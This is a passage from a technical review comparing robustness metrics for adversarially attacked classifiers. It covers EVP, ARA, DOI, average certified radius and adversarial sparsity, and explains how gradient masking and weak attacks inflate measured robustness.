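EVP ranks the resistant model higher if the minimum accuracy is set below about 22%, and the accurate model higher if it is set above that. At the default of 25%, EVP gives the same ranking as the ARA. At 60%, the resistant model scores 0 because its accuracy is below the minimum even without an attack.

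*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* found such reversals in a CIFAR-10 experiment with one ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. The ordinary network scored highest when the minimum was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, a network trained against L2 perturbations of 0.25 scored highest. As the minimum fell further, the top score went to networks trained against successively larger perturbations.

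With a minimum accuracy of 95%, the ordinary network therefore ranks as the "most robust" of the four, although adversarially trained networks withstand much larger perturbations before they reach chance. This ranking is reasonable for the postal service that loses money when more than 5% of answers are wrong, because a network that is less than 95% accurate even without an attacker is of no use to it.

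The choice of minimum can also change which of the two ResNet-44 networks of Woods and colleagues has the higher EVP. If their curves were straight lines, the 68.4% network would score higher for any minimum below about 57%, and the 87.4% network would score higher above that. At a minimum of 70%, the first network would score 0. With such a sharp cut-off, a clean accuracy of 69.9% counts as worthless and one of 70.1% as acceptable. The paper that introduced EVP proposes softer thresholds as future work.

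### Rewarding clean accuracy on purpose

Some researchers think a robustness score should favour models with high clean accuracy. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, test how well AI models answer questions about charts when the images are blurred, faded or partly covered, or the questions contain typing errors. These are accidental corruptions, with no attacker choosing the worst case. They argue that earlier scores treat equal losses as equivalent even when one model is much better than another on clean charts. Their score is the average, over three levels of severity, of:

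1 − (1 − P) / ((P/A)² + 1/A)

where A is accuracy on clean charts and P is accuracy on corrupted ones. A model that falls from 80% to 70% scores 0.85, while one that falls from 60% to 50% scores 0.79. Both lose ten percentage points, but the more accurate model gets the higher score, as intended.

A model that starts with higher accuracy still scores lower if its accuracy falls far enough. On corrupted images, InternVL2's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 38.7% at the hardest level, while GPT-4o's fell from 72.5% to 45.5%. GPT-4o scored 79.5 out of 100 and InternVL2 scored 76.2.

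However, the formula does not always reward clean accuracy. Moured and colleagues describe the highest score, 1, as the result when corruption causes no loss at all. But if accuracy does not change, the formula reduces to 1 − A(1 − A)/(1 + A), which gives:

| Unchanging accuracy | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.918 |
| 41% | 0.828 |
| 80% | 0.911 |
| 100% | 1 |

A model that is right 10% of the time on every version of the charts scores slightly higher than one that is right 80% of the time. A model that falls from 40% to 0% fails completely but still scores 0.6. The ARA rewards accuracy more consistently, because if two curves have the same shape and reach chance at the same perturbation size, the one that starts higher always has the larger area.

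### Is it a measure of robustness?

Accuracy on unattacked inputs is valuable in itself. Carlini and colleagues point out that giving up any clean accuracy for a defence may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm. Suppose that every attacker uses a perturbation size of 0.03, which reduces the accurate model's accuracy to 0 and the resistant model's to 20%. The accurate model gets more answers right unless attackers supply more than 69% of the inputs. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the accurate model is the better choice only when fewer than about 18% of inputs come from attackers.

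A buyer could therefore have good reason to prefer the model with the larger ARA, even if it is more fragile, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it is harder to attack. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that robustness is independent of accuracy, so a constant classifier must get the highest possible robustness score. The ARA gives the same classifier 0, so by this definition the ARA does not measure robustness.

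An earlier score combined accuracy and robustness explicitly. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) first defines a measure of robustness, the average size of the perturbation needed to fool a model. It then multiplies this by accuracy, divides by the perturbation size at which an ideal observer, such as a person, would see a different class, and gives the result a separate name, "Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers with Accuracy". Halving accuracy and doubling the average perturbation leaves this score unchanged, but readers can expect that trade-off because the name mentions accuracy.

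The ARA's full name also includes both qualities. Yet Woods and colleagues describe an ImageNet network whose ARA is 2.4 times the previous best as having "2.4× improved robustness". That ratio combines changes in accuracy with changes in resistance. Reporting A and S alongside the ARA would show how much of an improvement comes from each.

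## Comparison with fixed-budget accuracy and minimum-distance measures

Most published comparisons of robust models report either robust accuracy at a single perturbation size (fixed-budget accuracy) or some average of the minimal adversarial distances, d, rather than S or the accuracy-robustness area (ARA). All of these measures come from the same robustness curve, so one can work out when they will rank models by robustness in the same order.

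### Five numbers from one curve

The last two columns of the table give each number for the ten-image example, first with the original distances and then with the largest distance raised from 0.09 to 0.30.

| Measure | Place on the curve | Original | Largest d raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.03 | Height at 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median d | Where the curve crosses one half | 0.025 | 0.025 |
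| Mean d | Whole area under the curve | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| S | Where the curve reaches chance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ARA | Area above chance, up to S | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The ten-image curve is exactly 0.5 at every size from 0.02 up to 0.03, so the median is by convention the midpoint, 0.025.

The mean distance equals the whole area because each image adds a horizontal strip to it, as with the ARA, but without the cut-off at S. With n images, each strip is d long and 1/n high, so the strips add up to the average of d:

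E[d] = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of R(ε) dε

The mean distance has no upper limit and is infinite for a constant classifier, even though S and the ARA are 0. The median is 0 for such a classifier, as it should be, only if the class the classifier always predicts makes up less than half of the data. For example, if 60% of a set of X-rays show no nodule, a program that always answers "no nodule" has an infinite median distance.

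Another weakness of the median distance is that it is 0 for every model with a clean accuracy below 50%. The best ImageNet network of Woods and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 42.2%, so its median distance is 0, the same as for a network that gets everything wrong. With two equally common classes, chance accuracy is one half, so the median equals S. With more classes, chance accuracy is lower, so S can still distinguish between models that are right less than half the time.

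### Crossing curves and reversed rankings

If one model's accuracy curve is above another's at every perturbation size, that model ranks higher on every fixed-budget test and on mean minimum distance. These measures can rank the models differently when the curves cross.

Woods and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy curves cross at an RMSE of about 0.013, which is an L2 size of 0.72. CIFAR-10 models are usually tested at an L2 size of 0.5, which is below the crossing, where Mądry's network is more accurate. The next table gives rough estimates, which assume that both curves are straight lines and keep the same slope below chance. Only the ARAs are published values.

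| | Mądry and colleagues | Woods and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at L2 0.5 | 67% | 61% |
| Robust accuracy at L2 1.0 | 42% | 53% |
| Median d (RMSE) | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Mean d (RMSE) | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| ARA | 0.0124 | 0.0197 |

Mądry's network performs better only on the usual test, which measures accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. It should do best on that test, because Mądry and colleagues trained it against attacks of that size.

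Risse and colleagues found reversals among five small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their training. They published robust errors, which the next table converts to robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
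| Large margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. All three sizes are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so advocates of several methods could each choose an accepted size at which their method does well.

The reversals are not equally important, however. At 8/255, the network trained for large margins in two norms overtakes the adversarially trained one by 9% to 8%, but both are below the 10% that a constant classifier would achieve, and the ARA excludes this part of the curve. The robust-loss network's lead matters more, because it is 11 percentage points ahead of the adversarially trained network at 4/255, where both are well above chance.

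Risse and colleagues also prove that two classifiers' robust error curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every size in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every size in the second.

Their construction puts the data on a line. A small version needs seven inputs. Three belong to the left-hand class and lie 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 to the left of the point −4. Four belong to the right-hand class and lie 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 to the right of the point 4. Classifier A puts its decision boundary at −4 and classifier B puts it at 4, so both classify all seven inputs correctly. An attacker limited to a size of 4 can push only left-hand inputs across A's boundary and only right-hand inputs across B's:

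| Perturbation size | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

B is more robust at perturbation sizes 1 and 3, and A at sizes 2 and 4. Adding more inputs at alternating distances can make the ranking reverse any number of times, but the differences in error rate get smaller. With ten sizes in each set, the error rates in the published construction differ by only 1/41, or 2.4 percentage points. The theorem shows that results at a few sizes cannot guarantee a ranking at other sizes, but it does not show that the rankings of real models reverse often or by large margins.

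In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models at ten perturbation sizes. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across these sizes. Under L-infinity attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places. Some movement is unsurprising, because at very small sizes a ranking by robust accuracy is close to a ranking by clean accuracy.

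### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank models by the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which one calculates for a group of models as follows:

1. Estimate d for every image and every model.
2. For each image, keep the largest d that any of the models achieves. The robustness curve for these distances is the "defense frontier".
3. Divide the area under each model's own curve by the area under the frontier.

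Both areas extend to the size at which the frontier reaches zero, so each of them is a mean distance:

DOI = (mean d of the model) / (mean, over the images, of the largest d that any model achieves)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Scionis and colleagues describe the frontier as the maximum robustness at each perturbation size, but their formula takes the maximum separately for each image. The frontier can therefore be higher than every model's curve. It is the curve of a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the group's best model for that image.

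To see how much the index depends on the group, suppose there are two images and, at first, only models A and B:

| Model | d, image 1 | d, image 2 | Mean d | DOI among A and B | DOI after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 | – | 0.85 |

Adding model C almost halves the scores of A and B, although neither has changed. A DOI of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing which models were in the group. Scionis and colleagues address this by publishing a fixed reference group.

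The index divides both mean distances by the same number, though, so the order of A and B cannot change. For a given norm and set of images, DOI ranks models in the same order as mean distance. It is therefore as sensitive as the mean to a few very resistant images, and it does not subtract chance. Adding a constant classifier to the group would make the frontier's area infinite and the index unusable.

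For some models, the DOI gives a very different ranking from the standard test. These three CIFAR-10 networks are from the group of 20, and the accuracies are for AutoAttack at an L2 size of 0.5:

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62.2% | 14th | 73.9% | 3rd |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 58.9% | 16th | 60.4% | 7th |
| L-infinity | 71.1% | 4th | 59.5% | 8th |

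The third network is 12 percentage points more accurate than the second at the standard perturbation size, but their curves cross at a larger size, and the second network has a slightly larger area under its curve.

Under L-infinity attacks, the choice of measure matters much less. None of the same 20 networks moves more than two places between the ranking by accuracy at 8/255 and the ranking by DOI. The network with the highest DOI, however, is third by accuracy, 1.3 percentage points behind two networks that tie for first.

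### Averaging only the successful attacks

A reported mean distance also depends on how its authors treat images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and images on which the attack fails. Suppose an attack on the ten-image model cannot find perturbations larger than 0.05, so that it fails on the image whose distance is 0.09. The mean can then take several values:

| Image misclassified from the start | Image on which the attack fails | Mean |
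|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | Counts as 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Counts as 0 | Left out | 0.023 |
| Left out | Counts as 0.05 | 0.029 |
| Left out | Left out | 0.026 |

The first row is the capped average behind the ARA, since S is 0.05 here.

Leaving out failed attacks is the more serious distortion, because it can lower a model's score when the model improves. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe a software library from IBM that includes such a measure. They call it empirical robustness:

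empirical robustness = average, over successful attacks, of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Ignore the division by ‖x‖ for a moment. In the ten-image example, the attack succeeds on eight images that the model had classified correctly, and their average distance is 0.026. Now suppose that a better model raises the distances of the four most resistant of these eight beyond the attack's reach. The attack succeeds only on the images with distances of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, and the average falls to 0.015. The new model is at least as hard to fool on every image, but its score is 43% lower.

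Empirical robustness also differs from the robustness curve in how it defines a successful attack. Under empirical robustness, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. An image that the model misclassifies before any perturbation can therefore add a large distance to the average, whereas its distance on the robustness curve is 0.

Dividing the length of the perturbation by the length of the original image gives a larger ratio for a dark image than for a bright one, even when the change is the same. Changing every value by 0.01 gives a ratio of 5% if the original values are all 0.2, and 1.25% if they are all 0.8.

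The result also depends on the type of attack. The fast gradient sign method normally moves every value by the full permitted amount, so the average length of its successful perturbations mostly reflects the limit the tester chose. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still lists empirical robustness as a measure. Anyone who uses the measure should also report how many attacks failed.

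*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses two measures, adversarial frequency and adversarial severity. For a chosen size ε, adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose prediction can be changed by a perturbation of size ε or less. Adversarial severity is the average minimum distance to a changed prediction, taken over those inputs only. Lower severity is worse because smaller perturbations are enough to change the predictions. Like empirical robustness, both measures are based on changes of prediction, so frequency is the height of the margin curve at ε.

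Severity has the same flaw as other averages over successes. Bastani and colleagues tested LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, at an L-infinity size of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then trained it further on adversarial examples. They did the same with a larger network for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Frequency | Severity | Mean distance, capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, original | 7.15% | 12.4 | 19.46 |
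| LeNet, after two rounds | 5.03% | 11.7 | 19.58 |
| CIFAR-10 network, original | 61.5% | 2.82 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 network, after one round | 59.6% | 3.88 | 10.4 |

The further training reduced the number of vulnerable digits by 30%, but LeNet's severity figure got slightly worse. If the other distances had stayed the same, the digits that became safe would have had an average distance of about 14. They had been harder to attack than most of the vulnerable digits, so excluding them lowered the average.

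Bastani and colleagues call frequency the more important measure and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. One can also combine the two:

mean of min(d, ε) = frequency × severity + (1 − frequency) × ε

The last column of the table gives this capped mean, where d here is the distance to a change of prediction. It counts each resistant input as ε instead of leaving it out, and it improves for both networks.

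### Average certified radius

A similar problem has affected research on randomized smoothing, which takes a network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. The L2 size up to which the method can certify that answer is called the radius:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the network gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If p is 0.84, the radius is about σ. If p is 0.5 or less, the method certifies nothing. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over all test images, with a radius of 0 for images that the method gets wrong. Like mean d, ACR is the area under a curve, in this case the certified accuracy curve.

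In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR, because its true p is 1, for which the formula gives an infinite radius. In practice, the program uses a cautious lower bound on p, estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so the radius is finite but grows with the number of copies.

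They illustrate this with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image:

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The classifier with the higher ACR changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, while the 90% classifier's cannot exceed 1.28. Subtracting chance would correct the ranking in this case. The 90% classifier is right on every image up to a radius of almost 1.28, so the area between its certified curve and the chance line of one half is about 0.64, compared with 0 for the constant classifier.

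Their next objection is harder to answer by subtracting chance. As p approaches 1, the radius rises steeply. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. A developer can therefore improve the ACR by neglecting hard images.

To demonstrate this, Sun and colleagues took the simplest training method, which adds random noise to the training images, and changed it to concentrate on easy images. After a warm-up period, their program threw away the images on which the network was doing badly. It also showed the network the easiest remaining images more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on them. The results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 were:

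| Certified accuracy at L2 radius | Simple noise training | Concentrating on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 29.0% |
| ACR | 0.562 | 0.760 |

The second network had a higher ACR than any earlier method tested at this noise level, although its error rate before any adversarial perturbation was about 9 percentage points higher. The paper gives the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise some difficult faces.

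The ARA would also rank the second network higher. Interpolating between the published accuracies gives areas above chance of about 0.39 for the first network and 0.57 for the second. This ranking may be right, because the second network is much more accurate at radii of 1.0 and above. The comparison in terms of p exaggerates the bias somewhat, since anyone who cares about distance has reason to value an increase from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. Their experiment shows that an average distance can rise while a model gets worse on many inputs, and that developers can exploit this.

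Sun and colleagues also surveyed papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten that used customised models and claimed the best results so far, seven based that claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing certified accuracy at many radii, or the whole distribution of p. A model with a larger share of images than another above every value of p from 0.5 to 1 is better however many noisy copies the tester uses.

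### How many perturbations succeed

Every measure of d depends only on the nearest error. Suppose a defence removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image but leaves the smallest one. The robustness curve does not change at all. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, propose a measure called adversarial sparsity to detect such differences. For L2 attacks of size ε on one image, the procedure is:

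1. Pick a random direction.
2. Allow only perturbations of length ε that lie within an angle α of that direction.
3. Use a binary search to find the smallest α at which projected gradient descent succeeds.
4. Repeat for 100 random directions and average the angles.

A large average angle means that successful perturbations are rare. For L-infinity attacks, the measure starts from a random perturbation that moves every input value up or down by the full ε. It then counts how many randomly chosen values the attacker must be free to change to succeed.

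On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of L2 size 0.5, an undefended ResNet-18 had a sparsity of 0.18 radians, or about 10 degrees, so almost any direction had a successful perturbation close to it. Adversarially trained networks scored between 0.51 and 0.59 radians, or roughly 30 degrees.

Sparsity can distinguish between defences that appear equally ineffective on a robustness curve. Compressing images as JPEG files before classification left an otherwise undefended network with 0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity size of 8/255, but it raised the number of values that an attacker had to control from 57 to 81, out of 3,072. It did not increase sparsity against L2 attacks. Olivier and Raj conclude that JPEG compression removes some L-infinity perturbations, but that its apparent protection against L2 attacks probably comes from making gradients hard to follow.

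Sparsity can also distinguish between models when their accuracy has fallen close to zero. At large L2 perturbation sizes, an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one both had near-zero accuracy, but the adversarially trained model had more than five times the sparsity.

Among strong models, however, sparsity and robust accuracy were poorly correlated. Under L-infinity attacks, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 47.2% robust accuracy had a sparsity of 277, while a much larger network with 65.8% had a sparsity of only 202. The selection effect that distorts severity may also explain this result. Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only for images on which an attack can succeed. They suggest that better training first protects the images that had few successful perturbations, so the average then includes only the more vulnerable images.

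Whether the number of successful perturbations matters depends on the attacker. An attacker with full access to the model needs only one and can usually find it using gradients. An attacker who has to make a physical object, or who cannot choose every value freely, may fail more often if successful perturbations are rare. Olivier and Raj think accuracy should probably remain the main measure for comparing strong defences, with sparsity as a research tool.

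### The case for a fixed perturbation size

RobustBench still ranks models at a fixed perturbation size. According to Scionis and colleagues, as of 2026 it reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate leaderboards for L2 and L-infinity attacks.

Accuracy at a fixed perturbation size measures robustness to a definite threat. "For 60% of the images, no attacker who changes each value by at most 8/255 can cause an error" is a claim that anyone can try to refute by finding a perturbation. A buyer cannot tell from an ARA of 0.0124 how the model will do against any particular attacker. If the owner of a system knows how large a change an attacker could make without being noticed, the owner needs to know the accuracy at that size, and the model's behaviour under larger perturbations is irrelevant.

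A fixed perturbation size also makes testing easier to standardise. Testers run the same attacks on every model under the same limit, and AutoAttack has no settings for them to adjust. Because RobustBench sets the size in advance, developers cannot look at the curve first and then choose the size at which their model does best. Most adversarial training methods also need a size, so training and testing at the same one allows a direct comparison of the methods.

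A weakness of fixed-budget accuracy is that developers may train networks to resist only the perturbation size used in the test. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing, and saw the slope change at about the perturbation size used in training. They suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, with training pushing the decision boundary only just beyond the required distance. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has given reasons for the standard perturbation sizes.

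A robustness curve with the standard perturbation size marked keeps most of the advantages of both approaches. Readers can compare models at that size and see whether the ranking changes at a slightly larger one. From accuracy at 8/255 alone, they can't tell whether a model would do almost as well at 9/255 or fail completely.

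## How weak attacks inflate the measured perturbation size

All of these measures depend on the minimal adversarial distance, d. An attack can overestimate d by missing the smallest successful perturbation, but it cannot underestimate it. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a security guarantee needs a lower bound on d, a size below which no perturbation succeeds.

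### Errors in one direction

If no measured distance is below the true one, then at every perturbation size at least as many images seem to withstand the attack as really do. The measured robustness curve therefore lies on or above the true curve and reaches chance at the same perturbation size or a larger one. Any error in S or in the accuracy-robustness area (ARA) is an overestimate. Testing more images does not remove this bias, because errors in the same direction do not average out.

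An attack whose distances are all 20% too large makes S and the ARA 20% too large as well. The ranking of models would still be right if this error were the same for every model, but it goes wrong when the attack works better on some models than on others.

S is more exposed than the ARA to errors on the most resistant images. In the ten-image example, chance accuracy is 0.1, so S is the second-largest distance:

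| What the attack gets wrong | S | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| It measures a distance of 0.01 as 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| It measures the distance of 0.05 as 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| It fails on the image at 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| It fails on the images at 0.05 and 0.09 | infinite | infinite |

An error of 0.03 on one image adds 0.003 to the ARA in both cases, but it leaves S unchanged in one and raises it by 60% in the other. If the attack fails on two images at every size, measured accuracy never falls below 0.2 and both scores become infinite.

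S is infinite if the attack fails on more than a share N of the images. With ten equally common classes, that is more than 10% of the images. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 test images, two failures are enough. The attack of Woods and colleagues sets each image's best distance to infinity at the start and lowers it only after a success, so the distance would stay infinite for any image on which the attack never succeeded.

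### How masked gradients defeat an attack

Some attacks are weak only because they stop too early, and running them for more steps fixes this. Gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail on a model even though adversarial inputs exist nearby, is harder to fix.

Goodfellow gives an example that needs only one extra line of code. Take an ordinary, undefended network and round every colour value up to the next multiple of 1/c before the network receives it:

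h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c

With c = 255, an attack on the combined model goes as follows:

1. An 8-bit image file already stores its colour values as multiples of 1/255, so the rounding changes nothing and the network gives its usual answers. Any altered image file that fooled the original network still fools this one.
2. The attack calculates how the loss would change if each colour value moved by a tiny amount. The rounded value is constant between one step and the next, so the calculated slope is zero for every value.
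3. A gradient made up of zeros has no direction. Projected gradient descent stays where it is, whatever size of perturbation the tester allows.
4. The measured curve is a level line at clean accuracy, and S and the ARA are infinite.

Scaling each gradient to a fixed length, as Woods and colleagues do, can't help when the gradient is exactly zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for such effects in published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they describe three ways in which a defence's design can spoil the gradient, and a remedy for each:

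| Problem | Typical cause | The attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Run the model unchanged, but calculate the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to each input | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | Many passes through a network in a chain | Rewrite the problem in other variables, so that the gradient bypasses the chain |

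"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that had all claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on spoiling the gradients that attacks use. Under the paper's new attacks, at perturbation sizes that the defences' own papers had accepted, accuracy fell to 0% on four of the seven, to 5% and 9% on two others, and to 55% on the last. (Three of these figures are for defences tested without the adversarial training that their papers had proposed adding.) Mądry's adversarial training, which showed no sign of spoiled gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity size of 0.031.

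A model can also learn to mask its gradients without anyone intending it. Carlini and colleagues warn that this happens with weak forms of adversarial training. A network trained only against the one-step fast gradient sign method can learn to make its local gradient point in a useless direction, which lowers the training loss as effectively as real robustness would. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree and proposes measuring it directly, so that testers don't have to design a new attack for every suspicious model.

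### Signs of failure on the curve

A robustness curve that rises is proof of a failed attack. Two other shapes need more interpretation.

One sign of a weak attack is an accuracy curve that stays high however large the perturbation becomes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can turn every image into the same mid-grey. A deterministic classifier must then give the same answer for every image, so its accuracy is at most N, the chance level. The true S, the perturbation size at which accuracy falls to chance, therefore can't exceed 0.5 in either the L-infinity norm or RMSE. If measured accuracy is still above chance at that size, the attack has failed.

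Carlini and colleagues ask testers to check that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing under large perturbations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is stricter and requires accuracy to fall to 0% when the perturbation size is unlimited. This is also reasonable, because an unlimited attacker can replace any image with one that the model puts in a different class. The only exception is a constant classifier, whose accuracy stays the same under any perturbation.

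The other shape is a plateau, which may be genuine. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy at every size below 1. But a plateau can also come from the attack's settings. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested a small neural network that detects intrusions in computer networks, using the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They scaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1, allowed L-infinity perturbations up to 0.30, and averaged accuracy over that range. They call this average the Robustness Index, but it has the same formula as the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC).

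The one-step fast gradient sign method gave an index of 0.713. Projected gradient descent should have found more errors and given a lower index, but with ten steps of 0.01 it gave a higher one. They then varied the step length:

| Step length | Farthest move in ten steps | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
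| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The second column suggests a simpler cause than the clipping after each step, which Rajhans and Khawarev blame. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, so if the attack starts from the unaltered input, it produces the same perturbation at every limit above 0.1, and the curve must be flat there. The iterative attack beat the one-step attack only when its steps were long enough to reach the largest limit.

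They investigated because a one-step attack had beaten an iterative one, which Athalye and his co-authors list as a warning sign that something is wrong with the attack. Their list also includes a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one, and a search of 100,000 random perturbations finding an error that the gradient-based attack missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images. They also suggest attacking a similar, undefended model and trying the resulting images on the defended one, which avoids using the defended model's gradients.

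How smoothly an attack runs is a poorer guide. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of projected gradient descent on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. Across the adversarially trained networks, the loss rose similarly and successive gradients were about equally aligned, even where robust accuracy differed substantially.

Passing every test does not prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass their whole checklist.

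### One phishing detector, three attacks

Rajhans and Khawarev found the largest discrepancies on models made of decision trees. They trained XGBoost models and random forests, each of which combines the outputs of 100 or 200 trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a web address is longer than a certain length. Its output changes only in jumps, when a feature crosses one of these thresholds, so the model has no useful gradient.

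They attacked the models in three ways:

- ZOO nudges each feature by a small amount, watches how the loss changes, and uses the result as an estimate of the gradient.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.
- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class and searches along the decision boundary.

The table gives clean accuracy and the Robustness Index under each attack:

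| Data and model | Clean | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Intrusions, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Intrusions, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

The XGBoost phishing detector looks almost invulnerable, and more robust than the random forest, when ZOO is the only attack used. But under Square Attack, XGBoost's index is 0.362 and the forest's is more than twice that. Half of the web addresses in the data are phishing addresses, so a program that always gave the same answer would have an index of about 0.5, well above XGBoost's.

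ZOO fails because a small nudge rarely crosses a threshold in any of XGBoost's trees. Without a crossing, the loss does not change, the estimated slope is zero, and the attack moves in an effectively random direction. ZOO failed despite using 980 queries at each perturbation size on the phishing data, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In separate tests, Rajhans and Khawarev let ZOO estimate slopes for all the features instead of 12% of them, and take 200 steps instead of 20. Neither change lowered XGBoost's index on the phishing data. Doubling the iterations, the usual check, would therefore have been misleading.

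The gap persisted across repeated runs. Over five repetitions on each of four datasets, XGBoost's index was on average at least 0.53 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack. The comparison with HopSkipJump is less certain because HopSkipJump had a small query budget and ran on 120 examples instead of 300. It was stronger than ZOO on the phishing forest and weaker on the intrusion forest, so a tester could not have known in advance which of the two to trust.

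### Doubts about the published ARA values

Woods and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their own scores. When they smoothed the sharp corner of the ReLU activation function, clean accuracy rose from 56.5% to 78.0%, but the confidence-based (BTR) area fell from 0.0347 to 0.0261.

They offer two explanations. The smoothed network may have given up some resistance in exchange for accuracy, or the corner may have led the attack to overestimate the ReLU network's distances. To compare the networks at similar accuracy, they trained another ReLU network with a weaker penalty. It reached 77.1% accuracy, but its BTR area was only 0.0194. The smoothed network was therefore more resistant at about equal accuracy, and its true lead is probably larger if ReLU scores are inflated.

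A gradient-free attack could have helped decide between the explanations, but Woods and colleagues did not run one. They followed many of Carlini and colleagues' recommendations, but did not use gradient-free attacks or test whether attacks transfer between models. They thought gradient-based attacks were sufficient because their methods either act as a penalty during training or make gradients easier to follow.

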